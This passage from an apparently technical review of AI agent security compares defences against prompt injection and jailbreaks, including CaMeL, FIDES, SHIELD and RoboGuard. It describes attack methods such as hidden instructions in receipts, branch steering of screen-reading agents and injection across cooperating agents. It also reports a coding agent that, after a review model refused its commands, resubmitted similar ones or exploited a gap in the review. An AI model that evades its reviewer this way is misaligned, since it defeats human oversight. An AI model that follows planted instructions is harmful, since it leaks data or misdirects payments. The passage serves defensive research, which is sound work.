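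For Gemini 2.5, Google added successful attacks to the training data, paired with safe responses. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then let the attackers adapt to the new model, with these results for stealing a passport number:

| Tool and style of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary sentences (first attacker) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
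| Email, ordinary sentences (second attacker) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, ordinary sentences (first attacker) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, ordinary sentences (second attacker) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

Training stopped almost all attacks made of random-looking text but was much less effective against those written in ordinary sentences. The model did worst on the calendar tool, which Google had left out of the training data to test whether the training would generalise. The researchers acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's resistance from the 18% figure alone.

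An instruction added after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked better than the training. In the calendar scenario, it limited the first attacker's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. Combined with the training in Gemini 2.5, it reduced the rate to 6.2%.

The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for example with a travel agent. Shi and colleagues also think the warning and the detectors may be less effective against attacks that need several function calls, since their tests required only one. The tests used mostly text and left out the additional guardrails in Google's public products.

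### Agents that read screens

A computer-use agent has to find and click the right button and continue to the next page, so testing its guard model alone cannot show whether an attack would work. *VPI-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Cao, Lim and colleagues, tests the whole agent in 306 cases on working imitations of five popular web platforms. The user gives the agent an ordinary task, and a page it visits displays a harmful instruction. On some platforms, these instructions deceived agents with control of a computer up to 51% of the time and browser-only agents up to 100% of the time. Adding a defensive prompt helped only a little.

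Those tests used fixed attacks on agents that are now old. Developers publish more recent figures in the system cards for new models. VentureBeat reports results from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

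The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. Repeated attempts were not independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, eight would be enough to reach 79% (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79), but it took around 200. Some targets were probably easy to break while others resisted almost every attempt. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how much an attacker gains by retrying.

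Later models do much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are typical of real attacks. In a test by the security company Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

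OpenAI also used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan that covered coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards and how much from the model. The Claude figures may come from a different selection of attacks, so they do not establish that Opus 5 is safer than Astra.

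OpenAI's automated attacks succeeded against Astra in only 0.21% of attempts. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success, so retrying alone does not explain the 8.5%. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker of the same family as the one in its internal test, which may partly explain the gap. Gray Swan's attacks come from its competitions and include ideas from outside the company. But the collected attacks are a fixed set, so an attacker working directly against Astra might do better.

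Anthropic has since released more models, including the one announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). For any new model, a developer should look for an attack success rate measured on the kind of interface the agent will use, with adaptive attacks and a stated number of attempts.

### SHIELD and Agentic Moderation

Two defences for VLMs show how much a filter's effect can vary from one model to another. Both are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants a harmful answer.

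*SHIELD* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) places a classifier in front of the VLM. The classifier assigns the user's text and image to one or more of 45 categories, such as fraud or violent crime. Each category has an action (block, reframe or forward) and instructions on what the VLM should and should not do. SHIELD adds the action and instructions to the prompt. A block works only if the VLM complies, because SHIELD does not enforce it.

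*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), by the same researchers, adds another model that reviews the VLM's answer, describes any safety problem and prompts for a new version. The review takes about 1.5 seconds on average.

Both papers used 100 examples from each of five public datasets. Some contain plain harmful requests, some put the request into the image as text or a flowchart, and some pair a harmless picture with harmless words that together make a harmful request. This table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

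| Model | No defence | SHIELD (first paper) | SHIELD (second paper) | Review only | SHIELD and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% | 56% | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% | 52% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63% | 61% | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 23% |

The summary of *Agentic Moderation* gives a reduction of 7–19%, but the detailed results do not match it. With both layers, the rate changed by −15, −8, 0 and +17 percentage points. The two decreases are relative reductions of 22% and 11%, which do not match the published range either.

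The increase for Llama occurred because, without a defence, 73% of its replies neither refused nor answered the request, and many of these were irrelevant or made no sense. SHIELD's instructions led it to refuse more often, but also to give more harmful answers. Shi and colleagues warn about the same problem with agents, where a model that follows instructions poorly may look secure until someone improves it.

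SHIELD worked best on plain requests, where it cut LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers from 37% to 0%. It did much worse on requests inside images, which is a serious weakness in a defence for models that read images. The rate fell only from 66% to 62% when the request was text in an image, and it rose from 86% to 90% when the request was a flowchart.

All these attacks came from existing datasets, and the researchers did not revise them to get past either defence. The results therefore do not show how the defences would perform against an adaptive attacker. Even on fixed attacks, the two papers' figures for SHIELD's effect differ by 14 points for both LLaVA-1.6 and Llama, so differences of a few points mean little.

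### When two layers miss the same attacks

Suppose a company has two filters, one that misses 10% of attacks and one that misses 20%. The share that gets through both depends on how much their misses overlap:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. What happens to those 100 determines the result.

| Overlap between the filters | Attacks that get through both | Share of all attacks |
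|---|---|---|
| The misses are independent, so the second misses 20% of the 100 | 20 | 2% |
| The second misses half of the 100 | 50 | 5% |
| The second misses everything the first misses | 100 | 10% |

In the last case, the second filter adds delay and false alarms but no protection against these attacks. An adaptive attacker searches for attacks that both filters miss, so the average over a fixed set of attacks no longer applies.

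Guards that share training data or a vision encoder can miss the same attacks. For example, ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL were trained on the same dataset, so labelling errors or missing types of attack in it could affect both. Guards with the same vision encoder lose the same image details, and an altered image that misleads the encoder may also mislead the VLM and every guard that uses that encoder.

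The results from *Agentic Moderation* suggest that SHIELD and the review stop some of the same attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, SHIELD alone reduced harmful answers from 68% to 54%, so 79% of the successful attacks still worked. With the review alone, 81% still worked. If the two had worked independently, about 44% of requests would have produced harmful answers with both in place (0.68 × 0.79 × 0.81 ≈ 0.44). The actual figure was 53%, almost the same as with SHIELD alone. On LLaVA-1.6, the same calculation gives about 60%, and the actual figure was 63%.

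This is only an estimate, because answers vary between runs and the review also uses SHIELD's guidance. It does not test whether a shared encoder is the cause. That would require running two guards on the same attacks, recording which ones each guard misses, and repeating the test with a guard that uses a different encoder.

The Gemini results show that layers can also work better together than independence predicts. In the calendar scenario, the first attacker succeeded 94.6% of the time against the training alone and 10.8% against the warning alone. If the effects multiplied, the attacker would succeed 10.2% of the time against both together, but the measured rate was 6.2%. Google had used the warning to generate many of the safe responses in the training data, so Gemini 2.5 may have learned to follow it better. The attacker also developed different attacks for each set-up, so this comparison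 is not exact either.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they receive different information. One of Google's detectors compares the user's request with the model's response and never receives the outside text. An instruction on a receipt therefore cannot address it directly, and sending bank details to a stranger would look odd after a request to file a receipt. However, it would not detect a wrong total, so the check against the card transaction is still needed.

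### What filters cost an attacker

Developers who use filters generally do not expect them to stop everything. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one of several safeguards, along with access controls, safety training and monitoring. It can set a classifier to block more borderline requests, as it did for Claude Fable 5, but the classifier then blocks more harmless ones too.

Shi and colleagues argue that combined defences make attacks harder and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. The results from Claude Opus 4.6 support this to some extent. With safeguards on, all 200 attempts on a target failed 43% of the time. Two hundred strange receipts from one employee should attract attention if the company counts rejected claims and suspends automatic payment after a few.

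Retrying is less conspicuous when an attacker has access to the same model and filters, because they can develop an attack privately and send the company only the finished version. Google's automated attackers worked this way, and the training in Gemini 2.5 did not consistently increase the number of queries they needed to develop their best attack. For the first attacker, the number fell from 2,700 to 2,160 for email and from 4,320 to 2,160 for the calendar. For the second, it rose from 540 to 1,560 for email but fell from 16,740 to 12,480 for the calendar. The training did make the resulting attacks work less often.

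Defences are more clearly useful against people who reuse old attacks. The fall from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5 is encouraging for a company whose attackers copy what they find online, but it is a poor guide to how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Filters also catch accidental failures. NVIDIA's checks, for instance, caught most of the policy violations that its test chatbot had missed. A catch rate measured on a fixed test set is more informative about ordinary errors, such as misread receipts, than about attacks, because ordinary errors do not adapt to the filter. This holds only if the test set resembles the company's own documents.

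OpenAI tested agents on office tasks with confusing instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the agents both with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, such as before a purchase.

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
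|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to the weaker model and a small one to the stronger model. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates in normal use should be lower. The policy is also only an instruction that the model can fail to follow, whereas a separate filter can block an action.

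Agents sometimes try to get round a separate filter even when there is no attacker. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands before they run. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of test runs, usually by submitting a similar command. In 0.3% of cases, it exploited a gap in how the review was set up. GPT-6 Astra did neither in this test. A system that acts on an agent's commands should therefore treat repeated refusals as a reason to stop the task, whether or not an attacker is involved.

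## Can limited permissions contain the damage when the model is fooled?

When an attack or a mistake gets past the filters, permissions determine how much damage it can do. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the weakness that limited permissions address, which is that a system lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damaging actions, regardless of why the model went wrong.

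The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Google's *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, written for Android developers, recommends strict limits on a model's tools and permissions, and human approval for every high-impact operation.

### Least privilege and loss caps

The VLM in the expenses system only has to turn a photograph into a record, so it needs no access to the payment service. Ordinary code can do the rest by following a fixed plan.

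1. **Read.** The VLM returns the record.
2. **Compare.** The code checks the arithmetic and looks for a card transaction with the same total.
3. **Pay.** The code sends the amount to the payment service, which takes the bank account from the employee's own record.

An instruction printed on the receipt cannot add a fourth step, because no model determines the steps. It cannot redirect the money either, so an outsider who tampers with a receipt gains nothing. The VLM influences only the amount, and for card purchases the comparison checks that amount.

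Suppose the payment service automatically pays at most three claims a day for each employee, each for up to $100. The loss through automatic payments is then at most $300 per employee per day.

The payment service must count each claim and pay it in a single step. Otherwise, two claims that arrive at the same moment could both go through as the third of the day.

Losses can still add up across days and employees. An employee who took $300 on each of 20 working days would collect $6,000, and a fault that affected 500 employees at once could cost $150,000 in a day. A company therefore also needs a monthly limit for each employee and a daily limit for the whole system. These limits don't prevent losses by other routes, such as a manager approving a false claim for $5,000.

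### Actions that can be undone

Delaying a payment can make it easier to cancel. If the expenses system pays each day's approved claims the next morning, someone who notices a mistake in the afternoon can still stop the payment. Similarly, an agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it.

Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall bank details once a stranger has read them, so an agent that handles them needs tighter limits on where it can send data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action. Deleting a file that has a backup is much less serious than deleting the only copy, although the command may be the same.

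### How reliably people catch bad requests

Many systems require a person to confirm risky actions. This works only if the person reads the request and can tell that something is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

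Anthropic's own classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the study to support making that classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful because they had no real projects to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may just want the work done differently, but they seem to give plans more thought than single commands.

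Better information helps people judge an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. In one example, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the request alone gives no reason to refuse.

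| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

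Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last screen's advantage over the log was uncertain, as the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. A manager who sees one false claim in several hundred may well do worse. The Anthropic testers were probably closer to the manager's situation, because they were busy with other work and faced a single dangerous command.

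Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but quietly widens what the system trusts.

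The expenses system should therefore send the manager only claims that exceed the cap or fail a check. Each request could show the photograph, the record and the card transaction side by side, and identify the check that failed.

### Separating the planner from the content

A fixed plan of read, compare and pay is enough for receipts, but an assistant that accepts requests such as "pay the invoice Maria sent me" needs a model to work out the steps. If that model also reads it, an instruction hidden in the invoice can change the steps.

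Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's answers by names such as `$invoice-amount`, without receiving their text.

This separation can provide control-flow integrity, the guarantee that untrusted content cannot add or reorder the actions in a plan. If the planner wrote "read the invoice, then pay it", no text on the invoice can make the assistant email the company's accounts to someone.

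Control-flow integrity does not protect the values that pass through the plan. The invoice can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. The assistant then follows the planner's steps exactly but pays the wrong person. Protecting the values requires a second mechanism.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the two-model design with rules about where each value may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an assistant that sends emails. For a photographed invoice, the planner might write this program:

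```
photo = get_latest_photo()
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the account number and the amount due",
    photo, output_schema=Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account,
           amount=invoice.amount)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes the whole program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs.
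2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the photograph as a variable and does not show it to the planner.
3. The quarantined model reads the photograph and returns an account number and an amount in the required format.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Any value calculated from the photograph inherits the photograph's tags.
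5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call.

The policy for `send_money` might require a trusted recipient. The account number came from a photograph, so the interpreter would refuse the payment or ask the user to approve it. If the program took the account number from the company's supplier list, the payment could go ahead.

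Policies need careful design to avoid blocking legitimate payments. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. In the expenses system, this rule would block every payment that used the total from a receipt. The company could instead take the amount from the card transaction, or write a rule that accepts an untrusted amount of up to $100 when the recipient comes from the employee record.

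Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks some rules before the program starts. It converts the program into a map of possible states and searches every path for a violation, such as a payment that could happen before a required approval. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can try to repair the program. Checking in advance avoids stopping a task halfway, but the map simplifies loops, which can lead the system to reject a safe program.

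### What CaMeL costs, and where its guarantee ends

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the test, which may have affected its score.

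CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured success on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The same researchers found that the guarantee can fail when agents work together. In one test, three agents each ran CaMeL, and a database contained a hidden instruction. The first agent inserted text from the database into a request to another agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner followed the hidden instruction and emailed job applicants' details to an outside address.

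An expenses assistant could fail in the same way if it passed the receipt's note to a separate payment agent in a sentence such as "File this claim with the note...". Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channel. The design supports the guarantee more than these rates do, because the set of attacks was fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

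### How FIDES works

Microsoft's FIDES has the same aim but plans one action at a time. It attaches two labels to data, one recording whether the data is trusted and the other listing who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When data from several sources is combined, the label on the result includes the restrictions from every source. A summary of a trusted document and an untrusted one is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read the first document, and Ben, Carl and Dina may read the second, only Ben and Carl may read the summary.

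A typical task goes as follows.

1. The planner calls a tool, for example to fetch an email.
2. FIDES compares the labels on the result with the label on the planner's conversation. If adding the result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it in a fixed format.
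4. If the next step depends on the answer, the planner can open the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, FIDES checks its policies. One permits consequential actions only if trusted data led to them. Another permits the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

The fixed format limits how much an attacker can communicate to the planner. Suppose the planner's next step depends on whether an email contains a meeting request. If the quarantined model can answer only "yes" or "no", the email can cause a wrong answer but cannot deliver a new instruction to the planner. A company can therefore allow some actions to depend on yes-or-no answers while blocking those that depend on free text.

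Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks and none with them. Hiding the untrusted text stopped most attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. AgentDojo's own scoring gave three successes with the policy checks on, instead of none. The researchers' count left out several kinds of case, including attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions, so it would miss a failure such as a wrong total on a receipt.

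The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With policy checks alone, once the agent reads an untrusted email, its conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most of what it tries next. FIDES stores such text in variables outside the conversation, so more actions remain available. The travel tasks were an exception because the policy let many of the travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

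Some of the failures are intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. A system that does not follow instructions in documents cannot do those tasks automatically.

### CaMeL-NOVA and planning before the screen is read

A computer-use agent normally looks at the screen before every click, which exposes its planner to untrusted content in web pages and documents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system that avoids this exposure. Its planner writes a complete plan before anything reads the screen, with branches for everything the agent is likely to encounter.

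The plan repeats three steps.

- **Observe.** A quarantined VLM describes the screen or lists the items on it.
- **Verify.** Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "the claims page is open". It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
- **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that result. If the branch includes a click, the VLM finds the coordinates of the item the planner described.

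Part of a plan to file a claim might look like this:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "the claims page is open") == "OK":
    click(find("the button for a new claim"))
else:
    click(find("the link to the claims page"))
```

Real plans are much longer, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half the steps are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt. The planner's standing instructions cover common situations, such as cookie notices and clicks that have no effect.

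These preparations were essential. On 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, a version without the observe-verify-act method solved 11, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 35.

### Results on OSWorld

Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They first ran three undefended agents once on 339 tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. They then used each agent's model as the quarantined VLM in CaMeL-NOVA and tested it on the tasks the agent had solved.

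| Model | Tasks solved without the defence | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |

The paper's headline figure is that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That is the result for Claude with the best of five attempts, and with one attempt it retained 28%. The undefended Claude agent also solved only 37.7% of OSWorld tasks here, compared with the 58.1% it solves with 50 steps.

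Best-of-five results count a task as solved if any of the five attempts works, so matching them in practice requires a way to recognise the successful attempt. Failed attempts do no harm in a benchmark, but an agent that tried five times to file a real claim might file it more than once. The researchers suggest generating several plans and choosing the best before running any, but they have not built a way to choose.

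The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but that figure compares the best of three attempts by CaMeL-NOVA with one attempt by the undefended UI-TARS. CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 of the 339 tasks with three attempts, while UI-TARS solved 60 with one. With only one attempt, CaMeL-NOVA solved 51, so the small model performed slightly worse with the defence than without it.

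The choice of planner matters more than the choice of VLM. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, the three VLMs scored within four points of one another after five attempts. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and the others solved between 4 and 6. All of these models are now old. Strong models had smaller losses in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which suggests that current planners would do better.

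Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to computer use, which meant letting its planner read some yes-or-no results. This version solved about as many tasks as CaMeL-NOVA, with 20 of 60 on one attempt and 40 on the best of five, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA. CaMeL-NOVA calls its planner once per attempt, whereas the FIDES version calls it at every step and resends the whole history.

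### When false perception selects the branch

CaMeL-NOVA stops an image on the screen from adding an action to the plan, but what the VLM perceives still determines which branch runs and where each click lands. An attacker who controls part of a page, such as an advertisement, can make the VLM mistake one thing for another. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, it sent the agent to an attacker-controlled website, even though the agent took only actions the planner had written.

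One cross-check compares the VLM's answer with the page's underlying structure, and another uses a second VLM to examine the screenshot. In ten trials each, against different versions of the attack, the first caught six and the second five. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks, and the second on 3. An attack that used altered pixels got past the cross-checks even when they were set to accept many false alarms. Using both checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

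These samples are small, but a check that misses about half the attacks cannot be the main protection for a payment. Like a guard model, the check relies on a model's judgement of an image.

The plan limits what an attacker can achieve. One false perception may be enough to send the agent to the wrong page or make its task fail. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, which a request for a weather forecast would not produce. The attacker must also usually deceive the VLM at least twice, for example about the recipient and about the confirmation button, and the agent must be logged in to the payment service at the time.

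### Why a click is harder to govern than "send email"

A typed call specifies the action and puts each argument in its own field, where a policy can check it. In `send_email(recipient, subject, body)`, a policy can compare the recipient with a list of approved addresses. The equivalent in the expenses system is `pay(employee, amount)`, where a policy can check both the employee and the amount.

A click command specifies only a position, so `click(640, 412)` might open a receipt, delete it or approve a payment, depending on what is on the screen. To apply a rule such as "never approve more than $100", the software must find out what is at that position. If it uses the VLM for this, the rule depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. For this reason, Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA without policies on values.

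Developers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a typed call for anything consequential and leaving clicks for navigation. Where the agent has to use an ordinary website, the server can still apply limits, because a click on "Pay" becomes a request with an amount and a payee. Those limits depend on which account is logged in. An agent that uses a manager's login can approve whatever the manager can, so it should have its own account, with the $100 cap and no permission to change bank details.

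## Can a separate checker stop a robot from following an unsafe plan?

Language models that control robots usually issue typed calls such as `goto(doorway)`. Unlike a click, this call specifies both the action and its target, but a checker may still be unable to tell from the call whether it is safe. Going to a doorway is harmless in an empty office, but a robot that stops in a fire exit while people are trying to leave could trap them. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the same movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand.

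A checker for robots needs information about the scene as well as the plan. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several layers of guardrails that take context into account. Some of the same researchers built RoboGuard, which checks a plan against a map of the robot's surroundings.

### How RoboGuard works

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests RoboGuard with a wheeled robot that can go to places, explore areas and inspect objects. A language model turns the user's request into a plan made of these actions. RoboGuard checks the plan in five steps.

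1. **Rules.** Designers write general safety rules in plain language before the robot starts work. The main tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
2. **Map.** The robot's software uses its sensors to build a map, which it stores as text. The map lists places and objects, and records which places connect and where the robot can reach each object.
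3. **Constraints.** A second language model applies each rule to the map. It writes out its reasoning and then a set of formal constraints. It never receives the user's request, so a deceptive request cannot persuade it directly.
4. **Test.** Ordinary software turns the constraints into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. It runs the plan through the automaton one action at a time.
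5. **Result.** If the automaton finishes in an accepted state, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

The constraints are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", ¬ means "not", and → means "if the first part is true, so is the second".

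| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(¬goto(person_1)) | Never go to person 1 |
| G(goto(exit_1) → F(¬goto(exit_1))) | After going to exit 1, do something else instead of staying there |

For the first constraint, the automaton needs only two states, "not violated" and "violated". Suppose the plan is to go to the hallway, then the desk, then person 1. The automaton stays in "not violated" for the first two actions. The third moves it permanently to "violated", so the plan fails. Under the second constraint, a plan that ends at the exit fails, but one that continues to the desk passes. A plan must satisfy every constraint.

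### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour:

- detonating a bomb near people
- blocking an emergency exit
- finding a weapon
- knocking a shelf onto someone
- entering a prohibited area
- secretly watching a person
- driving into a person

Each attack had 210 trials, which covered ten versions of each request on three kinds of simulated map. Most of the attacks used RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a harmful request until the robot's planner accepts it. The table shows how often the robot carried out an unsafe plan.

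| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, developed without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted using RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with access to the map | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with access to the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| The same, with access to both | – | 5.2% |

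All the safe tasks, such as counting chairs or finding a lost computer, still succeeded. Even an attacker who knew the guard's internal state rarely got an unsafe plan past it. However, RoboPAIR had only five rounds to revise each request, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

The researchers then tested 35 harmful requests and ten safe ones on a real Clearpath Jackal robot. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, and all the safe tasks worked. Zero successes in 35 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. These attacks were not adapted to RoboGuard, and the simulated scenes were harder than the real ones.

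In one of the real trials, the attack was an instruction to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it from driving towards them.

Designers can change the rules for different jobs. For a simulated disaster, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, because the robot had to find victims, and added a rule against obstructing first responders. RoboPAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and the safe tasks still worked.

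### What the guarantee does not cover

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final stage always satisfies the constraints, whatever plan the language model proposes. But a plan can satisfy every constraint and still be dangerous if the map or the constraints are wrong.

If a person is missing from the map, or the recognition software labels them as a coat stand, no constraint keeps the robot away from them. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that such software can mistake a glass container for a plastic one or detect objects that are not there. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make RoboGuard fail, and say that the robot's perception needs safeguards of its own.

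An attacker may also be able to reach the shielded language model through the map. When the robot inspects an object, it asks a VLM about the object, and the answer can update the map. Text printed on a box might therefore end up in the shielded model's input, even though the user's request does not. The published attacks changed only the user's request, so they did not test this route.

Even with a correct map, the language model can write the wrong constraints. For example, it may not treat a hammer as a possible weapon. The constraints also have to cover every command that could cause the same harm. The `inspect` command drives the robot to the object, so a constraint on `goto` alone might still let the robot approach someone.

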